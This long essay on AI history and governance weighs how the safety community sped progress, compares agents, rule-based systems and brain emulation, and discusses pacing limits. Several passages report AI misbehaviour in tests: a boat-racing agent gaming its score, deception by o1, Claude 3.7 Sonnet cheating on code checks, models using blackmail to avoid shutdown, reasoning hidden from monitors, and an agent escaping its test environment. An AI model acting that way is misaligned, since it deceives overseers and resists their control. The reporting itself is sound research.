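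Some safety advocates on LessWrong concluded that their own community had done great harm. In a 2023 discussion, one participant angrily put the speed-up at about five years. Another had thought the usual guess was 10 to 40 years, and wasn't sure that five would outweigh the forum's work explaining the danger. A third gave only a 3% chance to a speed-up of more than a decade, because computing would get cheap enough within ten years for somebody to try the same experiments.

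The disagreement is partly about which date the community changed. One participant who doubted the large figures accepted that DeepMind and OpenAI might have made ambitious AI research respectable ten years early, but argued that AGI would have come less than four years later without them. Video games would still have funded fast chips, and researchers who started late on powerful hardware would have progressed quickly. But cheaper computing alone would have made up only about three of the ten years, so to keep the delay under four years, the latecomers would also have had to raise their budgets much faster than the real companies did.

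The ten-year head start is doubtful too. Hinton, LeCun, Schmidhuber and Sutskever worked on neural networks for reasons that had nothing to do with LessWrong, and Google had invested in the field because of speech recognition and AlexNet before OpenAI existed. Brockman's history shows how hard the motives are to separate. He first became interested in AI through Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, and he noticed deep learning because a programmers' news site kept reporting new uses for it. He might well have gone into AI without reading about its dangers.

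If the community's influence came mainly through OpenAI and DeepMind, removing it means removing both companies, which were the first to pursue large language models. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Baidu would have remained. A delay of two to five years seems plausible, somewhat longer than if only OpenAI were removed.

Even if people agreed on how much sooner language models arrived, they could still disagree about whether the effect was bad. One participant in the discussion of OpenAI argued that most safety research done before large language models rested on wrong assumptions about what AI would be like, so little useful research time was lost when the models arrived early. This argument holds only if AGI was not brought forward by as much as language models were. If both came three years sooner, researchers would have the same amount of time to study real systems before AGI, and the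 world would have three fewer years to prepare.

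## Could agents, symbolic systems or brain emulations have led instead?

Every estimate of OpenAI's influence assumes that language models were the next major development in AI, but in 2016 this wasn't obvious. Many people working toward general AI expected it to come from agents that learned to play games. An earlier generation had hoped to build it with hand-written rules, and a few writers thought scanned copies of human brains would come before either approach succeeded.

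### Agents trained by reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes an action, sees what happens and sometimes receives a reward, such as points in a game. Training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. In 2013 DeepMind combined this with deep networks and trained one design to play seven Atari video games using only the screen image and the score. By 2015 the design could play 49 games, and in 29 of them it reached more than three-quarters of a professional tester's score. The agent had about 38 days of practice at each game, while the tester had about two hours. The agent also started from scratch on each game, so learning one didn't help it with the next.

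DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. Its network had first learned to copy human experts from 30 million positions, then improved by playing against itself. The next year, AlphaZero learned chess without human games, by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours on thousands of Google's chips. Sutton said in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview with Patel, that AlphaGo was in some sense a scaled-up version of Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, with a new way of searching ahead.

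OpenAI wanted agents that could do more than play board games. In December 2016 it released Universe, software that let an agent use more than a thousand games and websites through a screen, keyboard and mouse. At OpenAI, Karpathy worked on an agent that could operate web pages, because he wanted something closer to an accountant than a game player. In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy*, another interview from 2025, Karpathy called the whole period of training on games a misstep and his own project "way too early".

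OpenAI's most ambitious agent played Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five fight over a map for about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a network with 159 million weights, most of them in a single LSTM. The agent played 80% of its training games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0, then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although the human players abandoned many of those games.

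The team simplified the task. The agent could play only 17 of the game's 117 characters, and hand-written code decided which items to buy. The agent also received the state of the game as numbers, because rendering images for every training game would have multiplied the computing power required. Whenever the game's publisher changed the rules, the engineers had to convert the old network into a new one, an operation they called surgery and performed about every two weeks.

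The Dota agent was anything but a neglected project. Berner and colleagues report 770 petaflop/s-days of compute, where one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day:

770 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 6.7 × 10²² FLOP

That is about 67 times the usual estimate of the compute used to train GPT-2, which OpenAI announced two months before the match, and more than a fifth of what it later used to train GPT-3. So lack of compute can't explain why agents fell behind. By 2019 they had received far more than language models, and it had made them extraordinarily good at one game.

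### Why text was cheaper than trial and error

Suppose an agent has to book a flight on a website, which takes ten correct clicks in a row, and there are 20 things to click at every step. If it clicks at random and gets a reward only when the booking goes through, it will succeed about once in

20¹⁰ ≈ 10 trillion attempts

An agent rewarded only for completing a ten-click task gets no feedback on its clicks until it first succeeds. If it starts with a network trained on millions of web pages that picks the right click 80% of the time, its chance of success is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so it earns rewards often enough that it can improve.

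Berner and colleagues trained their Dota 2 agent with rewards for intermediate achievements such as collecting resources, and they found these extra signals important. They could also run thousands of copies of the game at once. OpenAI estimated that the agent played for about 45,000 years in total, while a professional who has played for 10,000 hours has a little over one year of experience. Nobody can simulate 45,000 years of office work or laboratory research, and most real tasks don't come with a list of useful intermediate rewards.

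Text contains the results of people's past trial and error, and downloading it costs very little. Training on it also gives much more frequent feedback. A Dota agent that learns only from winning or losing gets one signal per game, after some 20,000 decisions, while a language model gets a correction at every token. Karpathy argues that agents needed this foundation, saying "You have to get the language model first". He describes pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution, which gives a newborn zebra enough built-in ability to run after its mother within minutes.

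Karpathy is judging with hindsight, and "misstep" understates what OpenAI learned from the games. Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that it came to believe in scale around 2017, after seeing larger runs work better in self-play and robotics as well as in language. It then looked for much more compute than it had planned to use. OpenAI later used proximal policy optimization, the algorithm behind its Dota agent, to train GPT-3 to follow human preferences. Without the game projects, OpenAI might have committed to language models later.

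Reward training returned once language models were good enough to build on. Pachocki dates the first convincing results to mid-2023, in an internal OpenAI project called RLSlow. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Training rewards chains that end in a correct solution, such as to a mathematics or programming problem. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a similar method in January 2025. By 2026 such models were operating computers and graphical interfaces, much as Universe's designers had wanted ten years earlier.

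Agents trained from scratch could have led in general ability only if text had been scarce or someone had built a simulation rich enough to teach skills that carry over to real work. Text would have been scarce without the web. The second condition looks much harder to meet, because skill at one game transferred so poorly even to other games.

### Sutton's case against language models

Sutton thinks the field has taken a wrong turn. In Patel's interview he argues that a language model learns what a person would say in a given situation rather than what will happen if it acts. He says it has no goal in the outside world, so no answer is right or wrong for it. While in use, it has nothing to check its knowledge against and doesn't change when something unexpected happens.

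He also doubts that language models are a good example of his own lesson about general methods. They use enormous amounts of computing but also absorb enormous amounts of human knowledge, so he expects methods that learn from experience to overtake them.

Patel replied that the two can be combined. Text gives a model reasonable first guesses, and reward then improves them, as when a model won a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad that year. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case because the consequences of a step can be computed, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world.

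The history of Go supports Sutton up to a point. AlphaGo began with human games, and the successors that skipped them were stronger. But Go has exact rules, so a computer can simulate millions of games, and most real tasks can't be simulated that way. The reasoning models support Patel, because the best general agents so far all started from text. Sutton said he was surprised by how well neural networks handle language, and Patel accepted that the models of 2025 couldn't learn continually on the job, as all mammals do. If continual learning turns out to need a design that learns from scratch, agents will have led in the end, though language models were useful along the way.

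### Programs built from rules

Rule-based AI had a chance to lead the field in the 1980s. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this" and combines them to reach an answer. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to check that customers' computer orders included all the right parts, and estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. A sizable staff had to update the rules whenever the products changed.

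After the expert systems boom ended, companies kept using the technique under other names. Communications of the ACM reports that expert-system rules returned in the 1990s as "business logic" and became central to network security. Expert systems worked well as software but failed as a route to general intelligence.

Language shows why symbolic systems couldn't go further. To find the verbs in "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana", a program needs the information that fruit flies exist and time flies don't. There seemed to be no end to such facts, and two large projects tried to deal with them in different ways.

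| Project | Period | Approximate cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982 to 1992 | $400 million | Fast parallel machines for logic, with few users |
| Cyc, United States | From 1984 | $200 million | About 30 million hand-coded facts and rules |

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project to build computers that would reason in logic, converse and translate. The planners aimed for at least 100 million logical steps a second, thousands of times faster than the machines of 1982, and by the end of the project the parallel prototypes had reached that range. But ordinary workstations had improved so much that few customers wanted a specialized machine, and the ministry gave the software away. The planners had assumed that speed was what computers lacked, but as with DARPA's Strategic Computing program, the faster machines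 did not turn out to be intelligent.

Cyc's founder, Douglas Lenat, thought AI lacked common sense and that people would have to type it in. He hoped that once Cyc knew enough, it could learn the rest by reading. Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project puts the total effort at about 2,000 person-years. That works out to 15,000 entries per person-year, or 60 per working day, at roughly $7 each. The whole GPT-3 project, including failed runs, cost about a quarter as much as Cyc. Cyc found some commercial customers but never became able to teach itself.

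The obvious fix was to extract the rules from text automatically, but a program that can do this reliably must already understand the text. IBM's speech researchers had avoided the problem by using a statistical system. By 1984 it could transcribe a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though a mainframe needed all night for each sentence. Their director, Fred Jelinek, joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. By about 1992, the year the Fifth Generation project ended, statistical parsing had replaced hand-written rules in mainstream language research. So if neural networks had never recovered, the statistical methods that Donoho has in mind would probably have led instead. Hand-written rules would have needed an easy source of common sense to make a comeback, and nobody has found one.

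### Are computer-checked proofs a partial return?

Language models now write proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a small program checks every step against fixed rules. By 2026 these proofs had settled some long-standing open problems. The earliest AI programs also proved theorems. In 1956 the Logic Theorist, by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, an attempt to derive mathematics from logic.

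DeepMind's AlphaProof combined a language model with two older parts, AlphaZero's learning method and the Lean proof checker. The model proposed proof steps, Lean accepted or rejected the finished proof, and the system learned from the result. AlphaProof and a geometry program together scored 28 of 42 points on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one point short of a gold medal.

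I would call this a return of symbolic systems, now used to check proofs. The Logic Theorist's designers wrote down both the rules of logic and the tricks for choosing the next step. Lean keeps the rules, but a trained network chooses the steps, which hand-written tricks did badly once the number of possible proofs grew very large. Lean's checks also provide a reward signal for training that a model can't earn with a persuasive but invalid proof. This supplies the "ground truth" that Sutton finds missing in ordinary text prediction.

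Lean has something like its own Cyc, a library of more than 200,000 theorems that volunteers have written by hand and that models use constantly. The library works because mathematical terms have exact definitions. Nobody has written down exact definitions of a fair contract or a good diagnosis, so the method doesn't extend to most of what Lenat wanted to cover. Lean's checker guarantees that a proof is valid, but a person still has to make sure that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant.

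### Copies of brains

Whole brain emulation would let engineers copy a working brain without first finding out how intelligence works. The Oxford roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) divides the task into scanning the tissue, turning the images into a model and running the model. The compute needed to run it depends on how much of the brain's detail the model must reproduce.

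| Level of detail | What the computer tracks | Operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | When each neuron fires and how strongly it affects others | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages and currents along every branch of each neuron | 10²² |
| Metabolism | Chemical concentrations as well | 10²⁵ |

Most experts at the workshop behind the roadmap thought brain emulation would need between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations a second. A supercomputer at Oak Ridge passed the low end in 2022. But if computing per dollar grows 1.4 times a year, reaching the high end on the same budget would take about 48 years longer than reaching the low end, so hardware trends alone are a weak guide to when emulation could arrive.

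Scanning has been the bigger obstacle to brain emulation. In 1986 biologists in Cambridge published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons, after more than a decade of tracing images by hand. No complete map of a much larger adult brain followed until October 2024, when the FlyWire project published the fruit fly's, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Neural networks traced the neurons through the images, and people then spent about 33 person-years correcting the mistakes.

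The fly map needed the kind of image recognition that took off after AlexNet. Tracing neurons by hand at the pace of the worm map would have been hopelessly slow for the fly, which has 460 times as many neurons, and even more so for a human brain, which has 86 billion. Emulation was therefore very unlikely to arrive before deep learning, though it could in principle have arrived before language models.

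Researchers almost immediately used the map of the fly's neural connections to build working simulations. Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, gave every neuron the same simple firing rule and took the connections from the map. When they switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the model activated neurons that control feeding, and experiments on living flies confirmed many of its predictions. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) took the wiring of the fly's visual system and used deep learning to train the unknown values until the network could detect motion. Its neurons then behaved much like those measured in 26 earlier studies.

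These results are impressive for such crude models, but neither model is an emulation. A map of connections leaves out most of the chemistry and reveals little about how a fly learns. The worm's wiring has been public for 40 years, but no simulation yet reproduces everything the worm does.

Emulations of larger brains remain far off. In 2025 a consortium published a map of a cubic millimeter of mouse cortex with about 84,000 neurons, but as of 2026 no one had mapped an entire mouse brain, which has about 70 million. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping one would cost billions of dollars. Harvard and Google's images of a cubic millimeter of human cortex took up 1.4 petabytes, so images of a whole human brain would take up more than 1.5 million petabytes. For emulation to have led, someone would have had to spend roughly as much on microscopes as companies later spent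 on chips, with no product to sell along the way.

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most detailed account of a world in which brain emulations came first. Copying an emulated worker would cost little more than the computer to run it on, so in his view wages would fall to about the price of that hardware. Most workers would be copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people, and many would think around a thousand times faster than humans. The economy might double every month or so. Biological humans would live off their investments.

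Hanson expected emulations to come first because he thought AI software was improving slowly. When he asked AI researchers how far their own subfields had come toward human ability in the past 20 years, they typically said 5% to 10%. At that pace the rest would take two to four centuries, while he thought emulation was feasible within about a century. The method was sensible, but it extended a trend from the years just before deep learning began to succeed, and most of the researchers he asked had little reason to know how much scaling would help.

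### What the order changed

Safety researchers once pictured dangerous AI as game-playing agents. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI pursue what people intend), recalled in a December 2022 post that the path to AGI had seemed to run through agents trained from scratch in many games. These agents would have pursued high scores and known little about human values. The post is preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism*.

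In 2016, an OpenAI agent learning a boat-racing game in Universe found a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit the same targets as they reappeared. It never finished the race and repeatedly caught fire, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

Besides the risk of choosing a bad score, some goals were hard to define in code at all. In 2014 Bostrom pointed out that nobody could write a computer program that defined happiness, because the definition would eventually have to be reduced to arithmetic. A language model learns a workable sense of the word from how people use it, and developers can then describe the behavior they want in plain English. Researchers can also read the model's answers and, to some extent, its reasoning.

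If most earlier safety work was misdirected, as the participant in the OpenAI discussion argued, the useful time for safety research runs from the first systems worth studying to the arrival of AGI. Suppose that without language models, general agents good enough to study appear in year 17 and AGI arrives in year 20. Researchers then have three useful years. If language models instead appear in year 5 and bring AGI forward to year 15, researchers have ten useful years, even though AGI arrives five years sooner. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on whether studying early chatbots teaches researchers about later systems.

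But some of the earlier work on agents mattered a great deal for language models. Researchers first tried training on human preferences with Atari games and simulated robots, and OpenAI later used this method for ChatGPT. One robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgments, each choosing which of two video clips looked more like a backflip. Earlier theorists had also warned that capable agents might learn to deceive people in pursuit of their goals, and some models began to do roughly that after heavy reward training.

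*Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in tests and that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to cheat on the checks meant to verify its code. It also reports that most early reasoning models resorted to blackmail in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. So language models may have postponed the problem of reward-trained agents more than they removed it.

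Leike, who now works on alignment at Anthropic, is optimistic. He reports that the company's models improved a great deal within six months in 2025, and that the blackmail behavior fell to essentially zero after some simple additions to the training data. The main evidence is an automated audit, in which one AI tries to provoke bad behavior and another grades the result. He calls the measure very imperfect, and he is judging his own company's products. He also says that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what the models produce, and that his team made little progress on hard tasks whose results are difficult to grade.

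That advantage is already shrinking, according to Pachocki. OpenAI avoids training on a model's reasoning so that the model has no incentive to hide its intentions in it. But models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other programs, which developers do have to supervise. Models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning down. If these trends continue, the benefit of having started with text will shrink as models become more capable.

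Learning from people also has drawbacks. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, saying that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from their training text, including spite and self-preservation as well as kindness. A Go program trained from scratch learns nothing about blackmail. A model can also understand human values without acting on them, and Pachocki warns that enough training on hard objectives can teach a model with well-meaning thoughts to bend them toward whatever the objective requires.

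Brain emulations would have begun with the values of the people who had been scanned, which sounds safer than agents or symbolic systems. But Bostrom worried in *Superintelligence* that emulation research would first produce brain-like AI, built by people who could copy some of the brain's mechanisms but not a whole person.

Nobody can compare these alternative histories directly, because no one has built a general agent from scratch or emulated a person. Language models fairly clearly gave researchers something useful to study earlier than agents would have. It is much less clear that this made the world safer overall, since general agents without text might have taken decades longer, and a company whose only product was AI that played Dota at champion level would have attracted far less of the money that now funds the field.

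## What the history implies for steering AI from here

Language models got ahead of game-playing agents and brain emulations because of decisions that people made for reasons other than safety. This raises the question of whether anyone could choose the next steps deliberately. In their 2025 essay, Barnett and colleagues, who founded the automation company Mechanize, argue that nobody can.

### The claim that nobody can steer

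Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can slow but not stop. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, including machines that replace workers completely, in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides, and that the only real choice is whether to speed up their development.

Part of their evidence is that inventors often reach the same idea independently at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately discovered the modern way to smelt aluminum in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The telephone clearly didn't depend on Bell, but famous cases like these don't show how common simultaneous invention is, and the estimates Clancy collected suggest it is rare. It is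 also weak evidence about the order in which technologies arrive, because two people can invent the telephone at the same time regardless of what else has been invented by then.

The case also draws on societies that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been separate from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet they too had irrigation, street grids, currency and a hereditary nobility. Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a point-by-point reply, notes that Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but never on carts, and that builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. Even where societies converged, they did so at very different times. Writing appeared in Mesoamerica more than two thousand years after it appeared in Mesopotamia. The comparison is therefore much better evidence that technologies eventually arrive than that they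 arrive on a fixed schedule.

Barnett and colleagues are most persuasive about technologies that have no substitute. They argue that governments could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job for about the same price. Nothing could replace nuclear weapons, so many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s, US restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years. An AI that can do any job would have no substitute either, so they expect that attempts to prevent it will fail. They count human cloning as an exception so far, but note that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

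Drago objects that no evidence could refute this. Whenever people refrain from building something, Barnett and colleagues can say that it offered no decisive advantage. Nuclear weapons also support their view less clearly than they suggest. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Treaties and alliances probably limited the spread of the weapons, though they didn't abolish them.

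Estimates of how much later deep learning would have developed without particular people or companies range from no delay to about eight years. Eight years is negligible in the history of civilizations, but it is a very long time for someone trying to prepare for powerful AI. Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, and much of steering AI would involve doing those things.

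*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technological determinist, uses the end of the British Empire as an example. The empire could not have lasted, but Canada and Australia gained independence slowly and peacefully, while Indian independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. The same reasoning suggests that even if full automation is coming, how quickly and in what way it arrives matters a great deal.

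### Contingency, foresight and control

Even if events could easily have gone differently, steering them also takes foresight and control. Someone must be able to tell beforehand which choice matters and in which direction it will change events, and someone must have the power to make that choice and make it last.

Suppose a choice can move an event by D years in a helpful or a harmful direction. A person has a chance c of making the choice stick and a chance q of picking the helpful direction. On average, the person gains

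gain = D × c × (2q − 1)

With three years at stake, an even chance of success and a 60% chance of being right, the expected gain is 3 × 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.3 years, or less than four months. If the chance of being right is only 50%, the expected gain is zero, no matter how contingent the event was.

| Decision | Effect on timing | Did anyone foresee the effect on AI? | Did anyone have control? |
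|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's neural network program, 2004 | 0 to 3 years | Partly | Yes, for a few hundred thousand dollars a year |
| Nvidia's CUDA, 2006 | Perhaps 1 to 3 years | No | Yes, Huang |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-2, 2019 | Almost none | Partly | No, since rivals soon built larger models |
| OpenAI trains GPT-3, 2020 | 1 to 2 years | Largely | Yes |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT, 2022 | 1 to 3 years | No | Yes |

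CUDA shows that a contingent event can offer little chance to steer AI if nobody can foresee its effects. In 2006, the best public evidence was that neural networks ran about 1.5 times as fast on graphics cards as they did with good code on an ordinary processor. Nobody could have inferred from this that the cards would revive a neglected field six years later. A government that wanted to speed AI up or slow it down would have had no reason to focus on a company that sold gaming hardware.

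Drago cites OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT as evidence that people can change the course of technology. But he says most people at the company didn't expect ChatGPT to succeed, so the release is a poor example of steering. He also overstates the effect when he says such choices brought general intelligence decades closer, because a similar chatbot would probably have come within a few years anyway.

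It is also much easier to tell that a technology will be important than to predict which way a particular action will push it. Altman and Musk were right in 2015 that AI would be very important, but OpenAI, which they co-founded, made language models arrive sooner and gave Google a rival to race against. If they wanted more time to make AI safe, founding OpenAI was more likely to work against that goal than for it.

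### What has changed since 2012

The years before AlexNet may be a poor guide to the present. Around 2010, four groups did most of the work on deep networks, so losing one could matter. If three groups each have a 20% chance of taking the next step in a given year, losing one lowers the chance that anyone does from 49% to 36%. If eight companies each have a 40% chance, losing one lowers it only from 98% to 97%. These percentages are invented, and real companies copy one another, but progress depends less on any one group when many are working on it.

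Drago thinks talented individuals still have great influence because so few people can advance the frontier. He cites Meta, which reportedly offered one researcher $1 billion and then $1.5 billion. The offers show how much the researcher was worth to Meta, but a company might pay that much to get a few months ahead of its rivals even if the field would lose very little time without him. Individuals may now have more influence over which company leads than over when a capability arrives.

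Governments have more to act on than they did in 2012. No official could have noticed a student training a network on two gaming graphics cards in his bedroom. Leading companies now train their models in huge data centers, and they buy the chips from a handful of suppliers that all depend on ASML's machines. Spending on that scale leaves records, and a government can inspect a data center or refuse an export license.

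Foresight has improved in one respect, since companies can use scaling laws to forecast a larger model's loss, though not its abilities.

### The limits proposed in late 2026

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that the leading laboratories accept common limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before passing each limit.

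OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed the week before. It measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and it is another way of writing the loss:

perplexity = exp(loss)

A loss of 2.3 gives a perplexity of about 10, so the model's uncertainty about the next token is the same as if ten tokens were equally likely. Lower values are better.

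Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), an education researcher, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits, in a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post. That seems slightly harsh, since OpenAI says it halted training and testing on its strongest models for a time because an agent escaped its test environment in September, and that it lost ground to competitors as a result. But a voluntary limit that nobody checks would be easiest to abandon when competition is fiercest.

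Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of pacing AI but criticized using loss as the measure. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and led the 2020 scaling-law study at OpenAI. His main objection is that loss doesn't capture what a model learns later through reward training. According to his figures, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on a combined measure of ability, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was more capable.

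Kaplan also warned that a company could change its training in ways that make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on the first stage would push companies toward more reward training, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against people's intentions. He would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. His objections are strong, though Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an interest in which measure the industry adopts.

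Limits based on compute have a similar problem. California's AI safety law, SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less, including some that advanced the frontier, and that most recent gains had come from better algorithms. His colleague Sam McCandlish said the threshold should be lowered to 10²⁵, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese report.

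A lower threshold would also become outdated. At the pace Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed for a given performance falls tenfold in about 27 months. A model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would fall below McCandlish's threshold in a little over two years.

Patel and Han (2026) suggest a slower pace in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models with the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the compute needed fell by a factor of 44 over six years, or about 1.9 a year, and a tenfold reduction takes about 3.7 years. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, and companies probably have better unpublished methods. The result still matters for enforcement, because an inspector can count chips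 far more easily than judge how well a company has filtered its text.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, worried that agreements to monitor large clusters of chips would now miss dangerous projects on smaller ones. A reply pointed out that Anthropic had said "most" models, so the strongest may have used more. The commenter guessed that matching the company's strongest public model would still take more than 10²⁶ FLOP, even with the latest methods. Both could be right at different times, since a compute limit may work for the newest abilities for a few years and then stop working for them.

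Governments could instead limit the compute a company uses for all its work on making AI more capable. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes rules for deciding which work counts, and it favors counting some harmless work by mistake over letting a company avoid the limit by relabeling its research. The history supports limiting this compute, because researchers found the methods behind deep learning through many trials. But some useful ideas need almost no compute to develop, so such a limit would slow progress without stopping it.

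### If AI does more of the research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside check by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's own tests of public models, which suggest that the relevant abilities are growing fast and getting harder to measure.

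In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give reasons for caution. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and on tasks whose success is easy to check, where it has improved rapidly. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

If AI learns to produce good research ideas, the people who keep unfashionable ideas alive will matter less. Neural networks needed stubborn supporters in the 1990s because few others would spend time on them. A company with thousands of automated researchers could routinely test neglected ideas if it had enough chips. Progress would depend less on insight and more on compute, and whoever allocates the compute would have more control over the direction of research.

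It would also weaken limits on the size of training runs. Suppose a rule freezes that size for one year but leaves research alone. Compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, and on the estimate by Ho and colleagues, better algorithms make it go about 2.8 times as far each year. Once the freeze ends and both trends resume, the remaining delay is

delay = ln 4.1 / (ln 4.1 + ln 2.8) ≈ 0.58 years

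or about seven months. If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, the same freeze would cause a delay of only about five months. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes Anthropic's concern that laboratories could use a pause to find better training methods. He adds that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in those methods as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

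The delay could be longer than this calculation implies, because some algorithms are worth using only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical design that saves 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP but is four times as efficient at 10²⁵. The transformer's growing lead over the LSTM looks like a real case. Human or automated researchers who can't run large experiments may overlook such designs. Davidson thinks the effect is small, but he is guessing at how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

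Faster research would not change society at the same speed. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the pace will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on AI's abilities. AI might speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. Regulators could therefore steer AI's effects through the rules for trials, hospitals and courts without regulating the models themselves. The history gives this some support, since Google demonstrated LaMDA in 2021 and kept it from the public. But institutions can slow only the uses that need their cooperation, and using AI to attack a power grid doesn't. Kapoor and colleagues want more spending on society's ability to withstand such harm, which they call the most neglected defense.

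### Changing the order of technologies

Even if every technology arrives eventually, people may be able to change which comes first. Differential technological development, an idea that Bostrom set out in 2002, means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. If a dangerous capability arrives in year A and a defense against it in year B, the world is exposed for

exposure = max(0, B − A)

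years. Bringing the defense forward by two years shortens the exposure as much as delaying the danger by two years, and it doesn't require rival companies or countries to agree on anything.

Drago's best example is renewable energy. Governments subsidized solar panels when solar power still cost far more than coal power. Each doubling of the total number of panels produced has cut their price by about 20%, so ten doublings bring it down to about a tenth. Video game buyers unintentionally did the same for graphics chips.

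Several findings from the history of deep learning support the approach:

- **Order.** Language models could have come after general agents if text had been scarce, so the sequence wasn't fixed.
- **Idle prerequisites.** The hardware for GPT-2 existed six to 13 years before anyone trained it. If the prerequisites for a defense are also lying unused, a determined sponsor could bring it forward by years.
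- **Neglected fields.** The Canadian program helped keep neural network research going on a tiny budget. Small sums matter most where few other people are working.
- **Tests.** Li's ImageNet contest and the speech contests that Sears started changed what whole fields worked on. A respected test of AI safety might do the same.

The history also contains warnings. Training on human preferences was a success for differential development, because safety researchers had it ready when it was needed for language models. But it also helped make ChatGPT popular, which drew more money into the AI race. Some defenses can't be developed before the threat exists, because researchers need something to study. Drago says that nothing forces cyberattack tools to come before cyberdefense tools. That may be true, because engineers already know what they are defending, but defenses are less likely to come first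 when the task is to control a kind of AI that nobody has built.

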